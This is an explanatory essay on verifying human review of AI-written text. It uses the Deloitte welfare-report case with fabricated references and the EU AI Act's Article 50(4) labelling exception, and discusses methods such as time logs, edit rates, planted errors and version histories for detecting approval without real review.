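In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system it uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. This was an "independent assurance review", in which a client pays an outside firm to report whether something works as it should. Deloitte's claim of human review was implicit, because a client who pays for assurance expects qualified people to take responsibility for the text.

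Deloitte's report was dated 4 July 2025. According to Accounting Times, Chris Rudge, who studies welfare law and policy at the University of Sydney, discovered the problem because the report credited his colleagues with work they had not done. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released correspondence that includes a journalist's enquiry about the suspect references. One was a supposed 2021 book on the welfare agency Centrelink, listed with a publisher and page numbers. According to BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*, the report contained more than a dozen fake references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court ruling.

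The *Australian Financial Review* published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. The Department of Finance then wrote to Deloitte to ask about the report's accuracy and footnotes. On 26 September the employment department replaced the report with a corrected version. On its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), the department describes the update as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. The new version also disclosed, as the original had not, that Deloitte had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

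Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, as the department's spokesperson told CFO Dive. That is about 22% of the original contract value.

Deloitte's main findings could be right despite the false references, since its staff might have examined the computer system thoroughly and let AI fill in the academic background. The invented quotation is more serious, because an official could have relied on it to decide what the law requires. Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have exposed it by looking up the ruling.

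The discovery also depended on luck. Rudge knew his colleagues' publications well enough to notice a title that none of them had written. If the AI had attributed the invented book to a less familiar scholar abroad, he might not have noticed.

Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reports that another Australian client, Western Australia, has since sought a refund for a report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums. The wrong sums suggest that review missed more than the fake references.

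### Reviews that readers cannot see

Errors in the published work made it possible to test the claims of human review at CNET and Deloitte. Without such errors, readers have almost no way to test these claims. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic briefly ran a blog called Claude Explains, which presented its posts as the work of its AI model, Claude. The company told the news site TechCrunch that its own experts and editors improved the drafts. Readers of a finished post could not tell how much an editor had changed, if anything. Anthropic took the blog down in June 2025, soon after the press reported on it.

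Publishing the drafts would have shown how much the editors changed, but not how much they checked. A careless editor could rewrite the whole introduction to a programming post and leave faulty code in place.

Some newsrooms have since made review a separate job. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a plan by Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer*. Reporters gather the information, a chatbot turns it into articles, and an "AI rewrite specialist" runs the chatbot and checks the facts. Quinn filled the post in January 2026. His plan makes a named employee responsible for checking, which is clearer than the arrangement at CNET. But the specialist did not do the reporting. If the chatbot changes "may close the school" to "will close the school", the specialist can catch the mistake only by checking the reporter's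 notes or asking the reporter. One person can do this for a few articles a day, but probably not for dozens.

### What Article 50(4) requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the law's rules on transparency. Under its fourth paragraph, organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose this to readers. They do not have to do so if they meet two conditions:

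1. the text has undergone human review or editorial control;
2. a person or an organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, including to AI-generated text produced before that date but not yet published.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets these terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. In the Commission's view, a text is published if a fairly large number of unrelated readers can see it, even if they have to pay. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and economic developments that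 people may debate. An AI-written summary of an article about a town council's decision and a listed company's AI-altered report to investors both need labels unless someone has reviewed them. A fantasy novel and a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations do not need labels.

The duty falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use the AI system and for how it is used. If a newspaper's journalists write with AI, the newspaper is the deployer. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency is not a deployer if it does not control whether or how the agency uses AI. A website that only passes on what others have produced is not a deployer either.

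A publisher that qualifies for the exception avoids the AI label and any loss of trust that comes with it. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. If European readers react the same way, publishers will have a reason to claim that someone reviewed the text. This incentive is good if it leads them to pay for real reviews, but a false claim brings the same benefit as long as nobody discovers it.

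The exception also fits awkwardly with the label's stated purpose. The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice on the subject say the label is meant to tell people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Yet if an AI system writes two articles and an editor checks one, only the unchecked article needs a label, even though both have the same origin. In practice, the label works more like a warning that nobody has taken responsibility for checking the text.

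That may be more useful for a reader to know, since almost every publisher may soon use AI somewhere. But it means a reader can trust the absence of a label only if publishers are honest about review. A person may have written an unlabelled article, AI may have written it and a person checked it, or the publisher may have broken the law by leaving the label off.

### What counts as human review

The Commission defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Fact-checking is a minimum requirement. Editorial control requires a responsible editor who actually exercises it and has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, including factual accuracy and the trustworthiness of its sources.

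The Commission also lists checks that do not qualify:

- superficial or purely formal checks, such as correcting spelling and grammar;
- the mere existence of an editorial policy;
- automated review;
- quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the substance.

In one of its examples, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-written articles, and a human editor then checks only the grammar. The publisher must label those articles. An AI-written safety warning approved by a public official needs no label, and neither does a company's AI-written sustainability report reviewed by compliance staff, provided that the official and the staff examine the content.

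This demanding standard clearly excludes most forms of nominal oversight. It covers three of the four things a reviewer needs, though not equally well. Competence is part of the definition of human review, and the power to reject a text is part of the definition of editorial control. Because the law accepts either one, a publisher could perhaps rely on a knowledgeable reviewer whose objections it was free to ignore. Access to evidence follows from the duty to check facts, since nobody can check a quotation without its source.

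The Commission does not mention the time spent on review. An editor who approves sixty AI-written stories in a shift cannot check the facts in all of them, so her approvals would probably fail the test. But an authority would first have to learn how many stories she had approved that day.

It is also unclear how much fact-checking is enough. An editor might verify every name, date and figure, or only the claims that would do most harm if wrong. Newspapers do not usually repeat all of a reporter's work, and they would have little reason to use AI if they had to repeat all of its work. But a reporter has normally spoken to the people she quotes, while an AI system may have invented both the person and the quotation. The Commission leaves the amount of checking to professional standards, which mostly developed for text written by human colleagues.

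A genuine review can still miss errors. The Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review, but most of the hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues tracked were still there after peer review. The exception depends on whether a competent person examined the text, not on whether the text is correct. This is fair to editors who make honest mistakes, but it makes violations harder to prove because a publisher can call almost any error an honest mistake.

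### AI changes after approval

The exception covers only the text that the reviewer approved. If a publisher uses AI to "modify, supplement, or reformulate" it afterwards, the Commission treats the result as unreviewed AI-generated text.

Suppose an editor carefully checks and approves an AI-drafted article on hospital waiting times. Another tool then shortens it for the newspaper's phone app and removes a sentence explaining that the figures come from one region. App readers now see a misleading version that no editor has approved, so the newspaper has to label it or have someone review it. Automatic correction of a misspelt name would presumably not require this, because the Commission refers to "substantive" changes when it explains how a publisher loses the exception.

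This part of the guidance closes an important gap, since many publishers produce summaries, headlines and translations of the same article for different readers. But to apply it, an authority needs to know which version the editor approved and when. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the missing sentence disappeared before or after the review.

### What publishers have to document

The EU's voluntary code of practice offers publishers a recognised way to show that they follow Article 50(4). Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office, wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate in July.

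Commitment 4 of the Code requires signatories outside the media to have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. They must identify who holds editorial responsibility and describe the measures and staff they use to make sure reviews happen. But they do not have to document "individual instances of human review or editorial control". Media companies that already follow editorial standards under a regulatory or self-regulatory system may apply their existing procedures.

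The experts' first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti* (European Commission, 2025), would have required information on when someone reviewed and approved each text and which version they approved. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), dropped both requirements.

| Requirement for using the exception | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
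|---|---|---|---|
| Name who holds editorial responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Describe review measures and staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record the date of review and approval | Yes | No | No |
| Identify the approved version | Yes | No | No |
| Special provision for media companies | No | May rely on existing processes | May rely on existing procedures |

### The difficulty of proof

Suppose an authority asks about an unlabelled, AI-written article published three months ago that contained a serious error. The publisher, which has signed the Code, produces its review policy and the name of the responsible editor, who says she checked the article before publication. She may have checked it, or she may have approved it after reading only the headline, and the publisher is not required to have kept any evidence that would show which.

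Under the Guidelines, having a policy does not by itself count as review, but the Code mainly requires publishers to have a policy that names a responsible person. The Commission says authorities will focus on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures. A publisher with a well-written policy and careless editors could therefore pass the usual inspection even if every article it published broke the law.

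The authority can ask for information, and it could interview the editor or compare the article with its sources. If the article cites a court ruling that does not exist, the editor will struggle to explain how she checked it. But these checks work only for texts with obvious errors. If an unreviewed article is accurate or its mistakes are hard to spot, the authority has little reason to investigate and little evidence to find.

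The Commission expects publishers who do not sign the Code to demonstrate compliance in some other way, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the Code, and it warns that authorities will probably need more detailed information from them. But if the Code is the benchmark, an authority will find it difficult to insist on records that signatories do not have to keep.

### Why the Code does not require records

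Bontcheva and colleagues explained in March that they had turned elements that went beyond the AI Act's obligations into voluntary measures. The Act's exception depends on review and editorial responsibility, and the Act does not mention a written record of either. Under the final Code, publishers may still record more about the nature of a review. The experts did not discuss the date and version requirements separately in their introduction, so they may also have had other reasons for dropping them.

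Proportionality is one likely reason for dropping the two requirements. CEPIC's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to give signatories more flexibility and reduce the burden of compliance. A village council with one part-time press officer should not need as much paperwork as a multinational bank, and filling in forms takes time away from checking facts. But the two dropped requirements would have added little work. The first draft would have accepted a file name or a web address as the reference to the approved version, and many publishing systems store the time of approval automatically. The burden of compliance is a much stronger argument against making editors explain how they checked each claim.

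Press freedom is a more serious concern. The Code's own terms bar it from affecting media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources. A government that dislikes an article about corruption could use an AI inquiry as a pretext to demand the newspaper's internal records. Notes from the review might show which documents the newspaper held, which claims worried its lawyers, or who had confirmed them. Journalists might then keep fewer notes, or sources might refuse to talk.

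This argument is convincing for detailed editorial notes. It is weaker for a date and a file name, which would reveal little about a source, though the timing of an approval could sometimes help an investigator. It does not apply to a bank's investor report or a consulting firm's study. The Code already treats media companies separately, so the experts could have kept the two requirements for everyone else.

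A date and a version number would have proved that somebody approved a particular text at a particular time. That would have helped to detect later AI changes, but it would not have shown that the person read the text. Each of the Wyeth authors could have supplied an approval date. Fuller records of what a reviewer checked could show more, but publishers would have to ensure that nobody filled them in afterwards.

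### Penalties and complaints

National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce product safety rules, are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 50(4). They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower amount.

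These sums are far larger than Deloitte's refund in Australia. A large fine could make careful review worth its cost even if the chance of discovery is low. For example, suppose a publisher saves €200,000 a year by skipping reviews. If it faced a 5% yearly chance of a €5 million fine, its expected fine would be €250,000 a year, and it would lose money on average. If the chance were only 1%, the expected fine would be €50,000, and skipping reviews would save money on average. The deterrent therefore depends heavily on whether authorities can prove that nobody carried out a review, and publishers decide whether to keep the best evidence.

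The right to complain may help, because outsiders found the errors at both CNET and Deloitte. But a person has to suspect that AI wrote an unlabelled text before complaining about it. Vocabulary is poor evidence that AI wrote a particular article, so a complaint will usually have to start from something more obvious, such as an invented reference.

### CNET's articles under the EU rule

The AI Act can apply to an American publisher that foresees its AI-written text reaching readers in the EU. It could therefore apply to CNET if CNET published the same 77 articles today, knowing that Europeans would read them.

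Some of the articles might fall outside the rule. An explainer on overdraft fees is probably covered, because it concerns consumers' finances and a practice that people debate. Instructions for closing a bank account inform the public but hardly merit public debate, so they may not be covered. The article on compound interest could go either way. CNET doesn't have to label an article that falls outside the rule, however poor the review.

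Editorial responsibility for the articles within the rule would be easy to establish, because CNET published them and could name its editor-in-chief. It would be harder to establish that the articles had undergone human review. CNET promised that an editor with expertise in the subject would review and fact-check them, which on paper matches the Commission's definition almost exactly. If CNET qualified as a media company under the Code, it could rely on that procedure without writing a new policy.

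The compound-interest article would probably still fail, if the rule covers it. It explained how to calculate interest, and the calculation in its example was wrong by a factor of 34. An editor could conceivably have checked the article and missed the error, but the minimum is a check of the facts, and this was the central one. An article that only left out part of a company's name would probably pass. Where an editor did not use the plagiarism checker properly, CNET's admission would be good evidence of carelessness, though copied phrases can be accurate and the Commission does not mention plagiarism.

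An authority would have to judge each article separately, and CNET's decision to correct 41 of them would not settle any single case. It would find nothing wrong if it looked only at CNET's procedures.

For articles that failed the test, CNET's original note about AI would not have been enough, because readers had to hover or click to see it, and a label has to be noticeable without any action by the reader. For articles that passed, the European exception would have let CNET leave the note out entirely. Readers would then have been worse off in one respect, because the note was obscure but anyone who found it could tell which articles to check for errors.

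### Deloitte's report under the EU rule

Suppose a ministry in an EU country had commissioned the Deloitte report and put it on its website. The report's subject, how a government treats people on welfare, is plainly a matter of public interest, but it is less clear who would have had to label the report.

Deloitte decided to use AI, so Deloitte was the deployer. It could argue that it wrote the report for a client and that the ministry chose to publish it. The Commission's example of a consultant advising a client on compliance gives this argument some support, but that kind of advice normally stays private. If both sides expected from the start that the public would read the report, it seems hard to deny that its purpose was to inform the public. If the ministry decided to publish only later, perhaps neither had a duty to label it, because Deloitte would not have written it for the public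 and the ministry would have passed on a text someone else had produced with AI.

If the rule did apply, Deloitte could avoid the label only by showing that competent people had reviewed the report. A review must at least check facts, and more than a dozen false references and an invented court quotation are strong evidence that nobody checked the sources. Deloitte's consultants may well have studied the ministry's computer system closely, and the firm might reply that reviewing the main findings was enough. The Commission does not explain how it would treat a partly reviewed text, though it would be odd to excuse an unchecked quotation from a judge in a report that a government might act on.

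The Commission describes editorial responsibility as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The ministry would normally hold that responsibility for its own website. But the first version of the Australian report did not mention AI, so an official in the same position might have approved the report without knowing that it contained AI-written text.

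## Detecting approval without review

An official who knew that AI had drafted a report could still read it carefully and miss its mistakes. Experts and novices alike tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. One published error therefore doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the text. To detect nominal oversight, an investigator has to distinguish reviewers who looked for errors and missed some from those who didn't look.

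### Why conscientious reviewers miss errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check statements about companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to decide whether the sentence was correct. The researchers wrote the sentences by hand, imitating errors that language models had made in an earlier study. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong sentence.

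Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions of the emission categories, although these were printed at the bottom of every screen. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Participants rejected fewer sentences when they had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics.

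Every participant believed the sentences came from AI, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have checked a colleague's work more carefully. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that made this comparison with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher reviewed a piece of student work, with a checklist showing which parts were right and a suggested score of five out of ten. The score was labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human colleague. It was always wrong, because some teachers were given work that deserved an eight and the others work that deserved a two.

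Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that when the suggested score was too low, the teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct one if the label said AI. When the score was too high, the label made no significant difference. The teachers apparently took harshness as a sign that the AI was rigorous. Yet most of them said they did not want to use AI for grading and rated it as less fair and less competent than a colleague. Sceptics did better in the emissions experiment, but a reviewer who says she distrusts AI may still fail to correct it.

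The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced, so experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. Hospitals would probably not keep using a product that was wrong this often, so the figures may not carry over to practice.

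The more accurate an AI system is, the harder its remaining errors may be to catch. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed targets at four times the rate when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* attributes this partly to people looking at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. An editor who has approved two hundred accurate AI drafts may search the next one less thoroughly without meaning to.

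Outsiders can sometimes find a fabricated reference in print, but people inside an organisation can look for more direct evidence of how its reviewers work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject what they see. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice mistakes inserted on purpose, though each of these signals can mislead.

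### Time spent on the review

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused to pay for tests and treatments. A computer program flagged claims for procedures that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

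One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each patient's file would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five working years.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of the letters. Cigna refused to pay $350 for his blood test, saying it was not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the file and found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients reach an independent review. Cigna had estimated that only 5% would appeal.

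Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from getting care. That may be true, but it does not show whether the doctors reviewed anything. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna members later sued, alleging that the company had broken state rules requiring a thorough and fair review.

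Cigna's letters to patients carried a doctor's signature, and many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Muney's defence would be reasonable if the letters had instead said that a computer had applied a list.

For a longer text, one can estimate the minimum time a real review would take. Suppose an AI-written report has 6,000 words and 40 references. At 238 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 25 minutes to read it once. If she spends three minutes opening each source and comparing it with the sentence that cites it, the references take another two hours. Ten such reports would take her about 24 hours, so if she approves all ten in a working day, she has not checked them this way. These speeds are assumptions, and an expert will already know some of the sources, but even if she skipped half the references, the ten reports would take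 about 14 hours.

A long review time proves much less than a short one. Software usually records when a reviewer opened a document and when she approved it, but she may have spent some of the time between on other things. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and the time a person took was almost uncorrelated with her accuracy. When the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct sentences.

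Short times can also mislead. A reviewer may have read the text on paper, or discussed every section with the person who ran the AI system, before opening the final version for a minute to approve it. An investigator should ask about this before drawing conclusions, although such an explanation is hard to imagine for 121,000 insurance claims.

Organisations often already have the records they need to detect approval without review. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these claims each had handled. But if an employer requires reviewers to spend at least two hours on each report, some will leave the document open for two hours without reading it.

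### Approval and edit rates

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems build and test, proposes comparing how often a reviewer overrules a machine with how often the machine is wrong. It says that an operator who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. That conclusion is too strong when the record is short. If 99% of an AI system's drafts are sound, a perfect reviewer rejects an average of one draft in 100, while someone who never reads them rejects none. The chance that all 100 drafts are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case even the perfect reviewer approves everything.

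A longer record is more informative. The chance that 300 drafts are all sound is about 5%, and for 500 it is below 1%. A reviewer who has approved 500 drafts without rejecting or correcting any has almost certainly let a faulty one through, though she may have read it and missed the fault.

These calculations depend on how many drafts are faulty. The reviewer's own record can't show that, so somebody else has to audit a sample. For research papers, assuming that 99% of drafts are sound is probably far too optimistic. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker on 60 randomly chosen published papers on AI and confirmed 263 mistakes by hand, more than four per paper. They considered 86 of these substantive. A reviewer who approved 99% of long research drafts without changes would deserve some suspicion, but the same rate might be ordinary for notices about library opening hours.

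The amount of editing is also easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who tried an AI scribe in the summer of 2024. The scribe listened to each consultation and drafted a note, which the physician then edited and approved. Across the 960 notes with editing figures, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

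The physician who changed 1.9% was not necessarily careless. When the physicians assessed 356 of the drafts for errors, they found nothing wrong with 68%, so leaving a draft alone was often the right decision. Another 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain. A physician who only deleted the mention of diabetes would have a much lower edit rate than a colleague who rewrote every paragraph in her own style but missed that error.

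Someone therefore has to read the edits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* criticises earlier studies for scoring how similar two texts were without showing what had changed. Counting errors before and after review is more useful. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review can evidently work very well, although that study looked at an older kind of software whose mistakes may have been easier to spot.

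*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections are not always a good sign either. Beck and colleagues included one correct sentence that participants could recognise as correct only if they understood a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. About 79% rejected it. A manager who looked only at rejection rates might have mistaken those errors for careful review. Reviewers who know that someone is counting their edits can also make a few trivial changes to every draft, such as replacing "use" with "employ".

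### Planted errors

A more direct method is to put known mistakes into the material under review and count how many the reviewer finds. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software projects the image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and gives feedback. Many countries require this. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

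Planted images are also meant to keep screeners alert by making threats less rare, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Chen and Howe describe experiments in which researchers inserted bursts of images with many targets into a long task where targets were rare. People missed fewer of the rare targets but raised more false alarms. In two of three such studies, they also became better at telling targets from harmless objects. In Chen and Howe's own experiments, volunteers searched for letters or simulated tumours. Adding images that always contained a target raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In the tumour experiment, volunteers found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms, but there was no convincing sign that they distinguished targets from non-targets better than under the usual system of two readers.

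Planted errors may therefore make an editor more suspicious without making her more perceptive. That could still be worthwhile, since looking up a correct quotation usually does less harm than printing a false one. But the planted errors have to resemble the ones she needs to catch. In one experiment that Chen and Howe cite, people who frequently saw a water bottle in the bags became no better at finding a rare gun. Similarly, an editor who keeps finding planted spelling mistakes may not get better at finding invented court rulings.

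The planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and the ratings implied that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. A gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it, or seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but 8% of those projected onto bags. A screener could score well by learning to recognise fakes, and an editor could do the same if the planted sentences were clumsier than the rest of the text.

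### Which errors to plant

Planted errors work best when they resemble the mistakes the AI system actually makes. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports an audit of finished papers written by AI agents. In four of the papers, people found one error in 559 checks of numbers and five in 150 checks of claims. Typically the AI had stated a conclusion for a wider class of methods or settings than it had tested. Wrong numbers were rare in these papers, so rather than plant one, a tester could strengthen a claim. One example in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changes "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

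The test should include omissions because they are common and hard to see. They were the most common fault in the AI-drafted clinic notes, affecting 18% of those assessed. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal drafting, points out that a text doesn't show what it leaves out, so a reviewer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. A tester can delete an unfavourable study from a review article to find out whether the reviewer knows the evidence or has only read the draft.

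Publishers cannot leave this part of the work to AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions.

### What a test score can prove

Even good reviewers miss some planted errors, so a score is hard to interpret without a standard. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which radiologists checked 200 reports seeded with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. Those reports were short and in the readers' own field, so 70% might be a reasonable standard for longer or less familiar texts.

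A reviewer who finds 70% of errors has a 30% chance of missing any one of them, so a single miss is weak evidence of inadequate review. If five errors are equally hard to find and finding one does not affect the chance of finding another, she will miss all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A reviewer who misses all five is therefore very unlikely to be reviewing at that standard.

Intermediate scores need more careful interpretation. The probability of finding exactly two errors out of ten is 45 × *d*² × (1 − *d*)⁸, where *d* is the reviewer's detection rate and 45 is the number of ways to choose two errors from ten. This is about 7.5% for a reviewer who hardly looks and finds only 5% of errors, and about 0.14% for one who finds 70%. This result is therefore about 50 times more likely at the lower rate.

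| Planted errors found, out of ten | Reviewer who finds 5% | Reviewer who finds 20% | Reviewer who finds 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| One | 32% | 27% | 0.01% |
| Two | 7.5% | 30% | 0.14% |
| Three or more | 1.2% | 32% | 99.8% |

But a score of two does not show that the reviewer barely looked. The score is even more likely if she finds 20% of errors, and she may be reading every word but lack the knowledge or sources to recognise most mistakes. If so, she needs training or access to the evidence, whereas a colleague who approves texts unread needs a different remedy.

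The meaning of a low score also depends on how common careless reviewers are. Suppose one reviewer in 100 finds 5% of errors and the other 99 find 70%. If a manager tests all of them, a reviewer who finds only two of ten errors has about a one-in-three chance of being the careless one, because competent reviewers are far more common and occasionally score that low. If the same reviewer gets that score again on a second test, the probability rises to about 96%. Managers should therefore repeat the test before accusing anyone.

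The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are equally hard to catch. If all five planted errors were like the ones that Beck and colleagues' participants caught 31% of the time, a typical participant would have about a 16% chance (0.69⁵) of missing all five, rather than 0.24%. Before using a set of errors to judge anyone, a tester should try it on people known to be reviewing carefully.

### Removing planted errors before publication

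Unlike a planted gun, which exists only on the screener's monitor, a planted error in an article could reach readers, so the tester has to remove every one before publication, including those the reviewer missed. For AI agents that carry out transactions, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* similarly recommends blocking the test actions before they take effect.

The safest way is to plant the errors in a separate copy that the publishing system will not accept, and to keep a list of them away from the reviewer. When she has finished, the tester shows her the list and transfers her genuine corrections to the clean version. She should then approve that version, since it is the one readers will see. Deleting the planted errors from the copy is not enough, because the reviewer may have changed other sentences to agree with them. For example, if the tester raised a death rate from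 2% to 12%, the reviewer might have added a warning that the treatment is dangerous.

Testing reviewers with planted errors takes time, and it would be reckless with a safety warning that has to go out within the hour. It is better suited to an occasional sample of routine work. Reviewers should know that the tests happen, but not when. Reviewers who don't know about them may feel tricked, and might waste a day investigating where a planted error came from.

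### Questioning the person who signed

Asking reviewers whether they reviewed a text carefully is not much use, even if they answer honestly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, found that users could keep prompting the agent and approving its actions while checking only whether the result looked plausible. Some did not notice at the time that they had become less careful.

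Questions about the content are more revealing, as in the old test of whether an author could give the talk in Acapulco. But a clever person can prepare for that talk just by reading the paper. The best questions can be answered from the evidence but not from the text. An editor could have asked a listed author on the Study 329 paper how many measures of depression the company had tested. Someone who had read only the paper would probably have said eight, but anyone who had also read the company's internal study report would have known that there were many more.

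Similar questions work for AI-written text. An editor could ask a review article's author which cited study she found least convincing and why, or what a source says just after the passage she quotes. She should be able to answer or know where to look if she checked the references last week, but she will have to guess if she has never opened them.

Honest reviewers can fail such a test, because people forget details within weeks and some become flustered when questioned. In the case of the glyphosate review, nobody asked for 25 years. Dishonest reviewers can also pass, because a company could brief its guest author, or someone who has read nothing could ask a chatbot to summarise the sources and predict the questions. After preparing, they might know the subject fairly well, but their answers would show what they knew at the interview rather than when they signed. It therefore helps to ask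 soon after approval and with little warning.

### Version histories

Many writing programs keep a version history, which records who changed a document, what they changed and when. Lawyers and researchers learned a great deal about the Wyeth articles by comparing drafts, and a publisher can do the same with AI-written text if it keeps the AI's first output. If the history shows that a chatbot produced a 2,000-word article at 10:02 and an editor approved it unchanged at 10:04, she can't have checked it unless she had seen the text elsewhere.

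An edit history can also provide good evidence that a review took place. If an editor replaced a wrong date with the right one, or softened a claim to match what a study had found, she probably consulted the source. One such correction is stronger evidence of review than many changes of style. But an editor who marks up a printed copy and asks an assistant to type in the changes leaves the same history as one who never looked. So does a careful editor who finds nothing to correct, and Gloria Bachmann, who signed one of the Wyeth reviews, could offer roughly that defence.

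A log of which sources the reviewer opened would help detect approval without review. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers had an AI model review AI-written drafts, some of which contained a single wrong figure. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one item in the records, and all of them when it could look up nine. When it could choose how much to check, it almost always checked either everything or nothing, apparently depending on whether checking seemed worthwhile. A log would have immediately shown which reviews involved no checking. It would show less about human reviewers, who can open a source without reading it.

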